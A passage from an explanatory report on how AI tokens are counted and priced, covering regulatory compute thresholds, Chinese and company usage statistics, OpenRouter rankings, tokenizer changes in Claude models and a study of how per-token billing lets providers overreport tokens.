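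A developer could avoid the threshold more effectively with a mixture-of-experts design, which can reduce compute per token many times over, or with distillation, which can transfer capability from a larger model whose training compute doesn't count. In the EU, the Commission could still designate the resulting model under Annex XIII. California's definition has no such fallback, so SB 53 doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is.

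A provider could more easily influence a disclosure stated in tokens, because it wouldn't have to train a different model. It could recount the same text with a more compact tokenizer and report the lower number, unless the AI Office insisted on native tokens. That could move a dataset near 10 trillion tokens into a lower band of the public summary.

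## Usage statistics of companies and countries, 2024 to 2026

Token counts in law mostly describe how developers trained a model. Companies and governments also count the tokens that finished models read and write, and publish the totals to show how much people use AI. Google said at its developer conference in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. In May 2026, it reported 3,200 trillion a month. China's government has made the token count a national statistic, and its officials describe the token as a unit of value.

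### China's official figures

China's National Data Administration announces how many tokens AI models process in the country on an average day. TechNode (2025) and Zhu (2026), in *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*, report the figures that the agency's head, Liu Liehong, gave at press conferences.

| Date | Tokens per day in China | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
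| End of June 2025 | More than 30 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | More than 140 trillion | National Data Administration, National Bureau of Statistics |
| June 2026 | More than 500 trillion | State broadcaster CCTV |

The June figure has the weakest basis. CCTV's report of 27 August, carried in 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, named neither an agency nor a method. Party newspapers and company executives have since repeated the number. But *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026) reports that a November blue book on China's internet, which draws on the agency's data, still gave the March figure of 140 trillion. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) reports that CCTV's "latest data" on 17 November were still "more than 500 trillion".

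If both figures are right, use grew 3.6-fold between March and June, after growing 1.4-fold in the previous three months. New models, the spread of agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) and a wider definition of use could each explain some of this.

The official figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports an official survey that put the year's total at 21.1 quadrillion tokens (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion) and daily use in January at just over 1 trillion. If daily use had risen linearly from there to 30 trillion in June, and then linearly to 100 trillion in December, the year's total would have been only about 14.8 quadrillion. The survey's total is possible if use rose early in each half-year and then levelled off. Otherwise, the survey must have counted tokens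 that the daily figures left out.

Provinces now also publish totals. 钛媒体's *截至10月底江苏月度词元调用量超450万亿* reports an estimate by Jiangsu's data bureau of more than 450 trillion tokens a month by the end of October 2026, up 30% in a month. That is about 15 trillion a day, or 3% of the reported national figure. Yet Jiangsu had about 209 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second). 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) gives 2,450 exaFLOPS for the whole country in July, so Jiangsu's share of capacity was about 8.5%. Jiangsu's data centres may do more training than others, or the province may count tokens more narrowly.

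### A unit of value with no standard size

At the March press conference, Liu also introduced an official Chinese name for the token, *ciyuan* (词元). *Ci* means "word" and *yuan* means "basic unit", though the same character is also used for China's currency. According to Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, Liu called tokens "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand". *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes AI companies selling discounted tokens to consumers in November's shopping festival. *“小词元”丈量发展大空间* (张 and 阳, 2026) reports that by December a language magazine had put *ciyuan* first among its ten expressions of the year.

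A token has no fixed size, unlike a kilowatt-hour, which is the same amount of energy whoever supplies it. Supporters often compare the two, but Wang Wei, a department head at the agency's research institute, conceded in September that the comparison is loose. In *对话国家数研院王威*, an interview with 李 (2026), Wang said the industry had no common standard for the value of tokens and that researchers were still working on how to count their production and consumption.

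A partial standard exists for service quality. In 新华每日电讯's *词元该如何定价？* (2026), Wang Yuntao, an engineer at a state research academy, describes a baseline that the academy drew up with more than ten companies. Under this baseline, a good service should produce at least 55 tokens a second, begin its answer within 0.9 seconds and complete at least 99.9% of requests. The baseline does not specify the size of a token. At the rates Playcode measured for English prose, 55 tokens a second is about 256 characters a second with GPT's tokenizer and 183 with Claude's.

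In November, Liu listed standards for metering and billing among the agency's next steps, according to 第一财经's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). In December, 张 and 阳 still described metering as a subject of research. Guangdong province and the city of Hefei are already building platforms that match token suppliers with users, though these platforms depend on uniform metering rules.

### What a total can include

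China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, so 500 trillion tokens a day would be about 700,000 per user, or roughly half a million words in English. Nobody types and reads that much in a day, so most of the tokens must come from something other than people's questions and the answers they see.

Google's figures for May 2026 give an idea of where they come from. The company announced about 19 billion tokens a minute through its API and 3,200 trillion a month across all its products:

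19 billion × 60 × 24 ≈ 27 trillion a day

3,200 trillion / 30 ≈ 107 trillion a day

The second figure is almost four times the first. If it includes the API, Google's own products account for about 80 trillion tokens a day. These products include Search, which shows AI summaries to people who haven't asked for them. The tokens used for those summaries should count when estimating how many data centres Google needs, but they are poor evidence that people choose to use AI.

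虎嗅网's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an analysis whose title complains that nobody yet knows how to count tokens, sets Google's two figures beside those of other companies:

| Company | What the figure covers | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | API | 22 trillion |
| Google, May 2026 | API | 27 trillion |
| Google, second quarter of 2026 | API | 32 trillion |
| Google, May 2026 | All products | 107 trillion |
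| ByteDance, by August 2026 | Unclear | 180 trillion |

ByteDance, which makes China's most popular chatbot, processes 6.6 times as many tokens as Google if its figure covers only an API, or 1.7 times as many if it covers all products. 虎嗅网 suspects that it covers all products, and thinks the national figure of 500 trillion tokens may as well.

#### Input, output, cached and reasoning tokens

A total also depends on which tokens of each request it includes, and this choice matters far more for agents than it did for chatbots. Suppose a program uses a model to complete a task in 20 steps, starting from 10,000 tokens of instructions. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens, 300 of them reasoning. After every step but the last, a tool returns 1,500 tokens of results. The program resends the whole conversation at each step, and the provider reuses its earlier processing where it can.

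| What the count includes | Tokens |
|---|---|
| All input and output | 590,000 |
| All except cached tokens | 48,500 |
| Output only | 10,000 |
| Output without reasoning | 4,000 |

The largest count is almost 150 times the smallest, although the model, the tokenizer and the work are the same.

The numbers in the preceding example are invented, but real usage data show the same pattern. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models. Agents' share of the tokens rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Cached tokens grew to between two-fifths and half of the total, so excluding them would nearly halve the count.

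Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Wang Yuntao points out that only the provider knows how many tokens came from its cache. Wang also cites a press test in which several platforms ran the same model on one school arithmetic puzzle, and the highest token count was ten times the lowest. The same model uses the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer is very unlikely to be the cause. Hidden instructions and different ways of handling the conversation are more likely explanations.

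#### Sound, video and double counting

Developers choose the rates at which speech and video add tokens. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, recorded speech takes about six times as many tokens as a transcript, so people who switch from typing to talking could raise the token total without saying anything more. An analyst quoted in *Libro azul de Wuzhen* says that producing a short drama with AI can take many more tokens than writing an article.

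Adding up companies' totals can count the same request twice. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, wants to sell them through Amazon's cloud service and share the revenue. If Moonshot reports every call to its models and Amazon reports every call it serves, a Kimi request served by Amazon appears in both totals. A national statistic has to avoid this, but the published Chinese figures come with no explanation of whether or how they do.

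Companies normally record usage in native tokens, so a national total built from their records would also mix many tokenizers. For Chinese text, measured differences between current tokenizers are mostly less than twofold. Wang Yuntao's statement that the same sentence can give several times as many tokens with one model as with another is true of Tamil. What the count includes affects the totals in the news much more than the tokenizer does.

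### Comparing China with the United States

There is no US total comparable to China's 500 trillion figure, though many reports treat that figure as evidence that China uses more AI than the United States. Google's 107 trillion and OpenAI's 22 trillion add up to 129 trillion a day, but that sum leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, among others, and includes many users outside the United States.

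Revenue gives the opposite ranking. 虎嗅网 puts annualised revenue in mid-2026 at more than $40 billion for OpenAI and about $65 billion for Anthropic, compared with about $4 billion for ByteDance's AI models, $1 billion for Zhipu and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The two American companies together earn about 18 times as much as the three Chinese ones. Revenue is also a biased measure of use, because Chinese companies charge much less and give a lot of AI away. Dividing each company's revenue by its tokens would be misleading, because OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions but its published token count doesn't.

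Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that China had 2,185 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June, but there is no US figure measured the same way. Investment is a rough substitute. According to Gordon, Alphabet and Meta spent $169 billion on capital projects in 2025, about six times the $29 billion that Alibaba and Tencent spent. Some of this money was not spent on AI, and cheaper construction in China could narrow the gap in capacity, but probably not close it.

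China's own figures also suggest that token counts have grown much faster than computation. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the reported daily token count rose about 17-fold, while AI computing capacity rose 2.8-fold. Electricity use by internet data services, a broader category, was a little over 40% higher in 2026 than in the same part of 2025. Better software, smaller models and busier chips can produce more tokens from the same hardware, and cached tokens need very little computation.

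It isn't clear which country a token should count toward. When a developer in Texas uses a Chinese model on an American company's servers, the token could count as Chinese because of who made the model, or as American because of where it ran and who paid. A comparison of national use would need to settle this first. China plausibly processes more tokens than the United States, but that doesn't establish that its people and companies use more AI.

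### OpenRouter's rankings

OpenRouter is popular with journalists because it publishes token counts for models from many developers. Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones there in February 2026. Xinhua reported that by 26 July they had led for 13 weeks in a row and held the top five places.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reports 165.94 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 13.94 trillion for American ones in the week of 23 to 29 November, a ratio of 11.9. EconoTimes names no source, but it reports that Chinese models had led for 31 consecutive weeks, the same number that Xinhua's OpenRouter series would have reached by then.

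EconoTimes calls the week's total of 252 trillion tokens "global" volume, but that is 36 trillion a day, or 7% of what China alone reportedly processes. The Chinese and American figures add up to 72 trillion tokens less than the total, a gap five times the American figure. Perhaps only the most-used models were sorted by country. If many of the remaining tokens came from less popular American models, the true ratio of Chinese to American tokens would be much lower than 11.9.

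OpenRouter's users are also unusual. Borri and colleagues found that the average account used more than five models, and they think the data overrepresent developers and other sophisticated users. People who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, and companies with a direct contract, don't appear. Users who compare many models are more likely to switch to a cheap one, which favours Chinese model developers.

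A single product can also change the ranking. Zhipu tested GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter before its release, and in less than a week the model processed more than 23 trillion tokens, a fifth of the platform's total. In the last full week of November, the token count for Chinese models rose by 49% and the count for American models fell by 27%. Changes of that size in seven days are weak evidence of the long-run preferences of either country's customers.

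The choice of tokenizer is a smaller problem here. If OpenRouter ranks models by native tokens, a current Claude model is credited with about 40% more tokens than a GPT model for the same English prose. This could reverse the order of two adjacent entries in the table. But even if every American model's count were 40% higher, the Chinese lead would only fall from 11.9 to 8.5 times. Recounting all the text with a reference tokenizer would fix this problem, but not those caused by unusual users, agents and cached tokens.

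### Why economists use token data

Token counts are still useful for following growth, because some of their faults cancel out. For small changes,

growth in tokens ≈ growth in text − growth in bytes per token

If a company keeps its tokenizer, the last term is close to zero as long as the mix of languages and content stays the same. If it changes its tokenizer, the effect appears once and then disappears. Google's monthly total rose 6.7-fold between May 2025 and May 2026, and a tokenizer that produced 30% more tokens would explain only a small part of that. The definition also has to stay the same, which is harder for outsiders to check.

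Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), an article from the US broadcaster NPR, describes how economists have begun to use such records. The records are available almost immediately and show what customers did rather than what they said in surveys. The main example is a study by Borri and colleagues of which companies' share prices rise when AI use grows.

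The study combines the weekly growth of three OpenRouter series (tokens, dollars spent and active users) into a single index, and all three contribute about equally. It then measures how closely each company's share price moves with the index. Shares in the fifth of companies that moved most closely with it later returned 0.60 percentage points a week more than shares in the fifth at the other end. Leaving out weeks with major model releases reduced the difference to 0.34 points, which was still statistically significant.

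Tokens from closed models, such as GPT and Claude, were more informative. The difference in returns was 0.52 points when the index used only these models and 0.23 points when it used open-weight ones. An index of raw token volume would give most weight to the models with the highest counts, which on OpenRouter are now mostly Chinese, many of them open-weight. The results also cover little more than two years, when investors were excited about AI, so they may reflect changing expectations more than any lasting effect.

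Borri and colleagues estimate that the world used 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month and that OpenRouter handled about 2% of them, but these totals are uncertain. China's official figure for March comes to 4.3 quadrillion a month, and adding Google's 3.2 quadrillion exceeds the top of that range. If the reported figure of 500 trillion a day is right, China alone would reach 15 quadrillion a month, and OpenRouter's share would be closer to 0.5%. This hardly affects the study's findings on share prices, which depend on growth rates, but it weakens any claim that usage on OpenRouter is representative of usage worldwide.

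Token use can also grow much faster than spending or revenue. Fortune (2026) cites analysts at the consulting firm Bain, who found that token consumption grew by 450% between December 2024 and December 2025 while the cost of tokens halved. If both figures describe the same customers, token use rose 5.5-fold and spending 2.75-fold. At MiniMax, token use in July 2026 was 20 times its January level, while annualised revenue grew only about fivefold between February and August. Revenue per token must therefore have fallen by roughly three-quarters, although 虎嗅网 describes token use and revenue as rising almost in step.

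### When companies and governments reward consumption

Token counts can fail as targets even when they work reasonably well as observations. In early 2026, some large companies began including token consumption in staff appraisals. According to 李, they stopped when the computing costs became too high, and then tightened employees' token limits. American technology workers called the habit of maximizing token use "tokenmaxxing", and Michigan Public reports that Uber and Amazon have since limited AI use to reduce their bills.

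Employees can easily raise their token counts. In the earlier example, splitting the task into 40 steps instead of 20 would increase the total from 590,000 tokens to 1.98 million, because each extra step sends the whole conversation again. An employee could also leave unneeded files in the conversation or ask for longer reasoning. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Global Times that paying staff more for using more tokens would obviously be unreasonable. Zheng would rather count the agents at work each day, which comes closer to measuring completed tasks.

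Chinese local governments mostly support the supply and purchase of tokens instead of setting consumption targets. Several offer small businesses token vouchers and loans. In one Beijing development zone, six banks have promised AI companies nearly 2 billion yuan in credit under a token loan scheme, according to 东方财富网's *“炼”出智能经济度量衡* (2026). Jiangsu has registered 61 token factories, operating centres and "supermarkets" across all 13 of its cities.

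It is too early to tell whether these policies will lead to waste, but the national agency is already concerned. Liu warned against low-quality duplicate construction in the November speech. A region that presents its token volume as an achievement also has a reason to prefer the broadest definition, at least until a national standard rules it out.

Beijing is considering a grading system that would reward token factories for how many models they can run and how fast they produce tokens. The system would not account for how much text each token holds, so two factories could earn the same score for speed even if customers of one waited longer for the same answer.

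## Prices per token and what a task costs, 2025 to 2026

Customers pay for many of the tokens in these totals. A provider counts each kind of token separately, multiplies each count by its price and adds up the results, as OpenAI explains for its own charges. The bill for a task is therefore

bill = sum of (amount of text × tokens per unit of text × price per token)

The sum covers uncached input, cached input, reasoning and the visible answer. A price list shows only the last of the three factors:

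| What determines the bill | Where a customer can find it |
|---|---|
| Price of each kind of token | The price list |
| Tokens per unit of text | The developer's tokenizer or counting service |
| Share of the input that comes from the cache | Usage records, after the request |
| Length of the reasoning and the answer | Usage records, after the request |
| Number of requests the task takes | The customer's own records |

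Anthropic lists five prices per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1: $10 for ordinary input, $12.50 to cache input for five minutes, $20 to cache it for an hour, $0.25 to read cached input, and $50 for output. Requests that don't need an immediate response cost half as much, and processing only in the United States costs 10% more. These prices don't indicate how much text a token covers.

Reasoning tokens usually cost the same as output tokens, even if the customer never sees them. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single price for "response and reasoning", though Google reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response. Invoices may not list reasoning tokens separately. According to the FinOps Foundation's guide *GenAI FinOps*, version 1.5 of the billing-data standard FOCUS will separate cached from uncached tokens and input from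 output, but not reasoning from the answer. Version 1.5 is due for ratification in December 2026.

### The new tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and left its prices where they had been for Opus 4.6. A million tokens cost $5 as input and $25 as output. Anthropic also said that a new tokenizer would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input, depending on the content.

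The only reason Anthropic gave was that the tokenizer "improves how the model processes text". This is plausible, since Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best token length falls as training compute grows. But other parts of the model changed too, so outsiders can't tell how much the tokenizer contributed to the model's better results. In a test by the website Claude Code Camp, summarised by daily.dev, Opus 4.7 scored five percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 at following instructions, a difference of one item in a sample of 20.

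For some texts, the increase in tokens exceeded Anthropic's range. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, used Anthropic's counting service on Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. The old tokenizer split the prompt into 5,039 tokens and the new one into 7,335, or 1.46 times as many. Willison therefore expected the new model to cost about 40% more. Claude Code Camp found ratios of 1.325 to 1.47 for typical programming material, such as instruction files, code changes and error reports.

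Token counts for other kinds of input changed less. A 30-page PDF needed 1.08 times as many tokens, and a small image took 314 instead of 310. A large screenshot needed three times as many, but Willison traced this to the model's ability to accept images at higher resolution.

Anthropic said that the net effect was favourable in an internal coding evaluation, where Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently at every effort level. The model ran from a single prompt with no further user input, and Anthropic warned that results might differ in interactive use. It also said that Opus 4.7 does more reasoning at high effort, which adds output tokens.

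Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI costs, reports that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, said the company had raised usage limits "to make up for it". The higher limits helped subscribers, who pay a monthly fee, but not customers who pay by the token.

### Why bills rose less than token counts

OpenRouter could measure the effect on real bills because it records two token counts for every request: the provider's native count and a count from a simple rule. The rule counts every four basic characters, such as English letters and digits, as one token, and each character of any other kind as one token. It serves as a reference tokenizer because it doesn't depend on the model.

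In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analysed more than a million text requests from customers who had switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 as their main model. The table groups the requests by prompt length, measured in OpenRouter's own tokens. The last column compares the average cost per OpenRouter token, which adjusts for differences in the amount of text.

| Prompt length | Native tokens for the same OpenRouter count | Share of extra prompt tokens that came from the cache | Median answer length | Cost |
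|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +45% | – | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +42% | 56% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | +34% | 9% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | +32% | 64% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | +32% | 77% | +19% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | +33% | 93% | +26% | +15.3% |

For prompts above 2,000 tokens, costs rose by 12 to 27%, clearly less than the token counts did. Summerville attributes most of the gap to caching, because cached tokens cost 90% less than ordinary input. For the shortest prompts, much shorter answers cancelled out the higher token count.

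The cache discount can't explain the gap by itself. If a tokenizer produces a third more tokens of every kind, the bill rises by a third, however cheap some of those tokens are. It rises by less only if the mix of tokens also changes. Suppose 80% of a prompt comes from the cache and the prompt grows from 100 tokens to 133. Its cost rises by 33% if the cached share stays at 80%, but by only 16% if that share grows to 84%. Customers who switched models probably also got more of their input from the cache, perhaps because their conversations grew longer or their software improved.

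The row for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens fits the explanation poorly. Hardly any of the extra tokens came from the cache, and the median answer was 30% longer, yet the cost rose by less than the token count. The cost figures are averages and the answer lengths are medians, so a few very long answers from Opus 4.6 could explain this. Unlike in Willison's test, the requests before and after the switch were also not identical.

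OpenRouter's figures show the cost of a given amount of text, but a model may need more or less text to finish the same job. *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, by Jellyfish, a company that collects data on software teams, comes closer to measuring the cost of the job. It examined 17,000 Claude Code users who switched to Opus 4.7, using a statistical model to adjust for differences in the type and amount of work they did. Switching was associated with a 17% increase in cost on average, and a smaller increase for users whose sessions involved more reasoning.

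Jellyfish suggests that input makes up less of the bill when a model reasons more. But Summerville found the same increase in output tokens as in input tokens, so a smaller input share wouldn't reduce the tokenizer's effect. Opus 4.7 may instead have needed less text to do the same work, as in Anthropic's internal test.

### Sonnet 5 and the current models

In June 2026, Anthropic extended the change to its cheaper Sonnet line. Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and has the same standard price, $3 for input and $15 for output. However, Anthropic charged only $2 and $10 until 31 August. Applying these prices to the counts that Willison made with both models gives the cost of sending each document a thousand times:

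| Document | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5, discounted | Sonnet 5, standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Human Rights, English | $7.07 | $6.68 | $10.02 |
| The same, Spanish | $10.72 | $9.49 | $14.24 |
| The same, Mandarin Chinese | $10.00 | $6.72 | $10.08 |
| A Python program | $132.04 | $112.23 | $168.34 |

During the discount, the price per token was a third lower than Sonnet 4.6's, but the English text cost only 5% less. After the discount ended, the English text cost 42% more than with Sonnet 4.6, while the Chinese text cost almost the same as with Sonnet 4.6.

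Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* confirms that Fable 5.1 uses the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7, and Fable 5.2 has kept it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a price cut in November from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40. Because the tokenizer did not change, the same text costs 20% less.

It is less certain which tokenizers the other leading models use. GPT-6 very probably uses the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have kept it. Gemini 4 may use Gemini 3's tokenizer. Customers can check by sending the same text to an old and a new model and comparing the input token counts.

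Those counts are also needed to compare the costs of models with equal list prices. Since 1 December, Google has charged $4 for input and $20 for output with Gemini 4 Argon. CloudZero lists the same prices for Claude Opus 5.5. If both models use their predecessors' tokenizers, the same English prose costs about 40% more with Claude.

### When the lower price gives the higher bill

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token, but it can cost more for the same text because Claude uses more tokens. Playcode's 2,115-character English passage is 636 tokens for Claude and 454 for GPT, so sending it a thousand times costs $5.09 with Fable and $4.54 with Astra, or 12% more with Fable. Playcode's TypeScript code takes 73% more tokens with Claude than with GPT, and sending it costs 38% more.

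The break-even point is the ratio of the two prices. With Fable at $8 and GPT at $10, Fable is cheaper only if it uses less than 1.25 times as many tokens as GPT for the same text.

A task also includes output, and the length of the output can reverse the result. Suppose that each model reads a 46,600-character report, reasons about it and writes a 2,330-character answer. At the rates for English prose, the report is 10,000 tokens for GPT and 14,000 for Claude. The example assumes 5,000 reasoning tokens for GPT and gives Claude either the same amount of reasoning text or half as much:

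| | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2, equal reasoning | Fable 5.2, half the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $0.100 | $0.112 | $0.112 |
| Reasoning | $0.250 | $0.280 | $0.140 |
| Answer | $0.025 | $0.028 | $0.028 |
| Total | $0.375 | $0.420 | $0.280 |

Fable costs 12% more than Astra, as it did for the passage, if both write the same amount of reasoning text. It costs 25% less if it writes half as much reasoning text as Astra, and the same if it writes about 16% less.

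For agents, the price of cached tokens can matter more than the advertised input price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million cached tokens, compared with OpenAI's $1 for GPT-6 Astra. The 20-step agent task from the discussion of usage statistics uses 38,500 tokens of new input, 541,500 cached tokens and 10,000 tokens of output. If these are GPT tokens and Claude needs 40% more for the same text, the task costs $1.43 with Astra and $1.25 with Fable. Fable's figure includes a 25% surcharge for storing new input in the cache, the rate Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1. Without caching, the task would cost $6.30 with Astra and $7.06 with Fable.

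### Reasoning, retries and cost per completed task

Differences in token counts between tokenizers are fairly stable for a given kind of text, and for English prose they rarely exceed 40 or 50%. The number of reasoning tokens varies far more. The same model may produce a few hundred for one question and tens of thousands for another, and the customer pays the output price for all of them. In the example above, reasoning accounts for two-thirds of the GPT bill, and the answer itself costs less than three cents.

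A more expensive model can be cheaper for a task if it needs far fewer tokens. Jellyfish cites a comparison by Tunguz in which Opus 4.5 used 76% fewer tokens than Sonnet to reach the same result. Opus cost $5 and $25 per million tokens, and Sonnet cost $3 and $15, so

relative cost = (5 / 3) × 0.24 = 0.40

Opus was therefore 60% cheaper for that result, even though its price per token was 67% higher. Ordinary tokenizers don't differ enough on English text to produce such a reversal. OpenAI makes a similar case for GPT-6 Astra, saying that it trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

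Retries matter because a failed attempt costs money too. If every attempt costs the same, has the same chance of success and can be repeated until one succeeds, then

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / probability of success

A model that costs $0.28 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.56 per completed task. One that costs $0.42 per attempt but succeeds nine times in ten costs about $0.47 per completed task. These figures leave out the time people spend checking the results, which would increase the more reliable model's advantage.

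The FinOps Foundation therefore recommends that companies compare the cost per successful outcome and agree on what counts as success before they start. Because the same request can take different amounts of reasoning each time, it also suggests reporting the median and a high percentile instead of an average.

Measured costs per task are still rare. Jellyfish found that the top 10% of users by consumption had about ten times the token cost but only about twice the throughput. It puts the cost for some of these users at around $90 per pull request, a set of code changes that a developer submits for review. Jellyfish suggests that the new tokenizer may have raised this to more than $125, which assumes an increase of about 40%. Its own estimate of the increase is 17%, which would give about $105. A pull request can be a one-line correction or a major new feature, so cost per pull request works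 best for comparing similar work.

### Charts of falling prices

Charts of AI prices usually show dollars per million tokens, often on the assumption that a token is the same amount of text throughout. When a tokenizer changes, the price of the text changes by both factors:

change in price of text = change in price per token × change in tokens per unit of text

The price of Claude Opus fell from $5 per million input tokens in version 4.6 to $4 in version 5.5, a drop of 20%. If Opus 5.5 uses the tokenizer of Opus 4.7 and a text takes 30% more tokens than it did with Opus 4.6, sending that text would cost 4% more (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04) despite the lower price per token.

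A large price cut can also be missing from a chart. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the standard input and output prices but cut the price of cached tokens from $1 to $0.25. In *Two Meters*, paddo (2026) priced ten days of work with Claude Code at Anthropic's list rates. Cached tokens made up 67% of the cost of the 8,002 steps that used Fable 5, so cutting their price by three-quarters would have halved the bill for the same work. Anthropic advertised savings of up to 45%.

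Those savings applied only to customers who pay by the token. Within two days of the release, some subscribers complained that Fable 5.1 used up their five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. paddo concludes that the reported savings and the complaints are both accurate, because the lower cache price doesn't apply to subscriptions.

Several prices can be valid for one model at the same time. In a promotion that ran until 30 November, Google gave customers half their spending on Gemini 4 Argon back as credits, which reduced the effective input price from $4 to $2. A chart of effective prices would show the price doubling in December, while a chart of standard prices would show no change.

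Prices per token are more reliable for comparing companies that run the same open model, because those companies normally use the same tokenizer. A lower price then means a lower charge for the same input and output. The FinOps Foundation reports that prices for the same model have varied by as much as 30% between companies. It warns that speed, context limits and numerical precision can also differ, so the cheaper service may not be as good.

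Over longer periods, improvements in the models are the larger problem. If a new model completes a task with a quarter of the tokens at the same price per token, the cost of the task falls by 75%, but the token price does not change. If customers start using models that reason at length, token prices can fall while the cost of an answer rises. In the Bain figures on token use, prices halved in 2025 but spending rose 2.75-fold.

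### Why customers may not be able to check the count

The bills so far are based on the assumption that providers report tokens honestly. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025; later published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) shows that charging by the token gives providers an incentive to misreport tokens and overcharge, but it presents no evidence that any provider has done so.

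The problem arises because a model can produce the same text with different tokens, as with "lowest" earlier. In the paper's example, a model answers a question with "Damascus", which it produces as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". If the provider reported four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", the customer would see the same word but pay twice as much.

The provider's profit on an answer is

profit = charge for the reported tokens − cost of the tokens actually generated − cost of altering the report

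The middle term depends on what the model did, so it stays the same whatever the provider reports. If altering the report is cheap, a longer count increases the profit. Competition can strengthen the incentive to overreport. A dishonest provider could advertise half an honest rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens and earn the same from each answer while attracting more customers.

#### Why a price per character removes the incentive

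Artola Velasco and colleagues look for prices under which a provider never gains by reporting a different tokenization. They consider additive prices, where each token has a price and the charge is the sum. The argument runs as follows:

1. All tokenizations of the same text must cost the same. Otherwise, whenever the model produced a cheaper one, the provider could gain by reporting a more expensive one.
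2. Vocabularies normally include every single character, so "Damascus" can also be eight tokens of one character each.
3. The two tokens "Dam" and "ascus" must therefore cost as much as those eight characters.
4. The same reasoning applies to the text of any single token, so each token must cost the sum of its characters' prices.

The charge must therefore be linear in the count of each character. Prices may differ between characters, but if they are all the same, the charge is a fixed price per character. Any such pricing removes the incentive, because changing the tokenization doesn't change the characters.

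The word "only" applies to additive prices. A flat fee per request would also give the provider no reason to overstate the token count, but it would encourage shorter answers and less reasoning.

A provider could switch to a price per character without changing its average profit margin by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character in its answers. At Playcode's rates for English prose, output would cost about $12.01 per million characters with Claude Fable 5.2 and $10.73 with GPT-6 Astra. The margin on individual answers would vary. In a test with a small Llama model and an initial margin of 20%, 92.4% of answers remained profitable. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English.

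#### How easily could a provider hide it?

One safeguard would be to make providers publish the probability the model gave to each reported token. A customer could then challenge a sequence the model was very unlikely to produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible sequence is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

But a dishonest provider needs only a somewhat longer sequence. The researchers built a simple method that looks for one and reports the true sequence if the alternative would look implausible. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, with the models set to produce unusually varied text. For the small Llama model, the method raised the token count by up to 11.2% when the settings allowed many unlikely tokens, and by at most 1.8% and 0.28% under two stricter settings. The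 extra revenue could exceed the cost of running the method.

These increases are smaller than the announced increase from Anthropic's new tokenizer. The method also worked only at settings that made the models more random than usual, which some people choose for creative writing. But customers usually can't see the probabilities, so a dishonest provider would face fewer constraints than in this test.

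Providers that overreport tokens also risk breaking their contracts and damaging their reputations. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have taken such risks when the rewards were large, and that many small AI providers have less reputation to lose. If the tokenizer is published, customers can recount the tokens in visible answers and look for persistent differences from the billed counts. Anthropic provides both the counting service and the bill for Claude, so a match between them shows that the company's figures are consistent but doesn't independently verify them.

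Pricing by the character wouldn't prevent every kind of overcharging, because a provider could still make its model write longer answers than necessary. Overcharging for hidden reasoning would be even harder to prevent, because the customer can't count its characters or its tokens.

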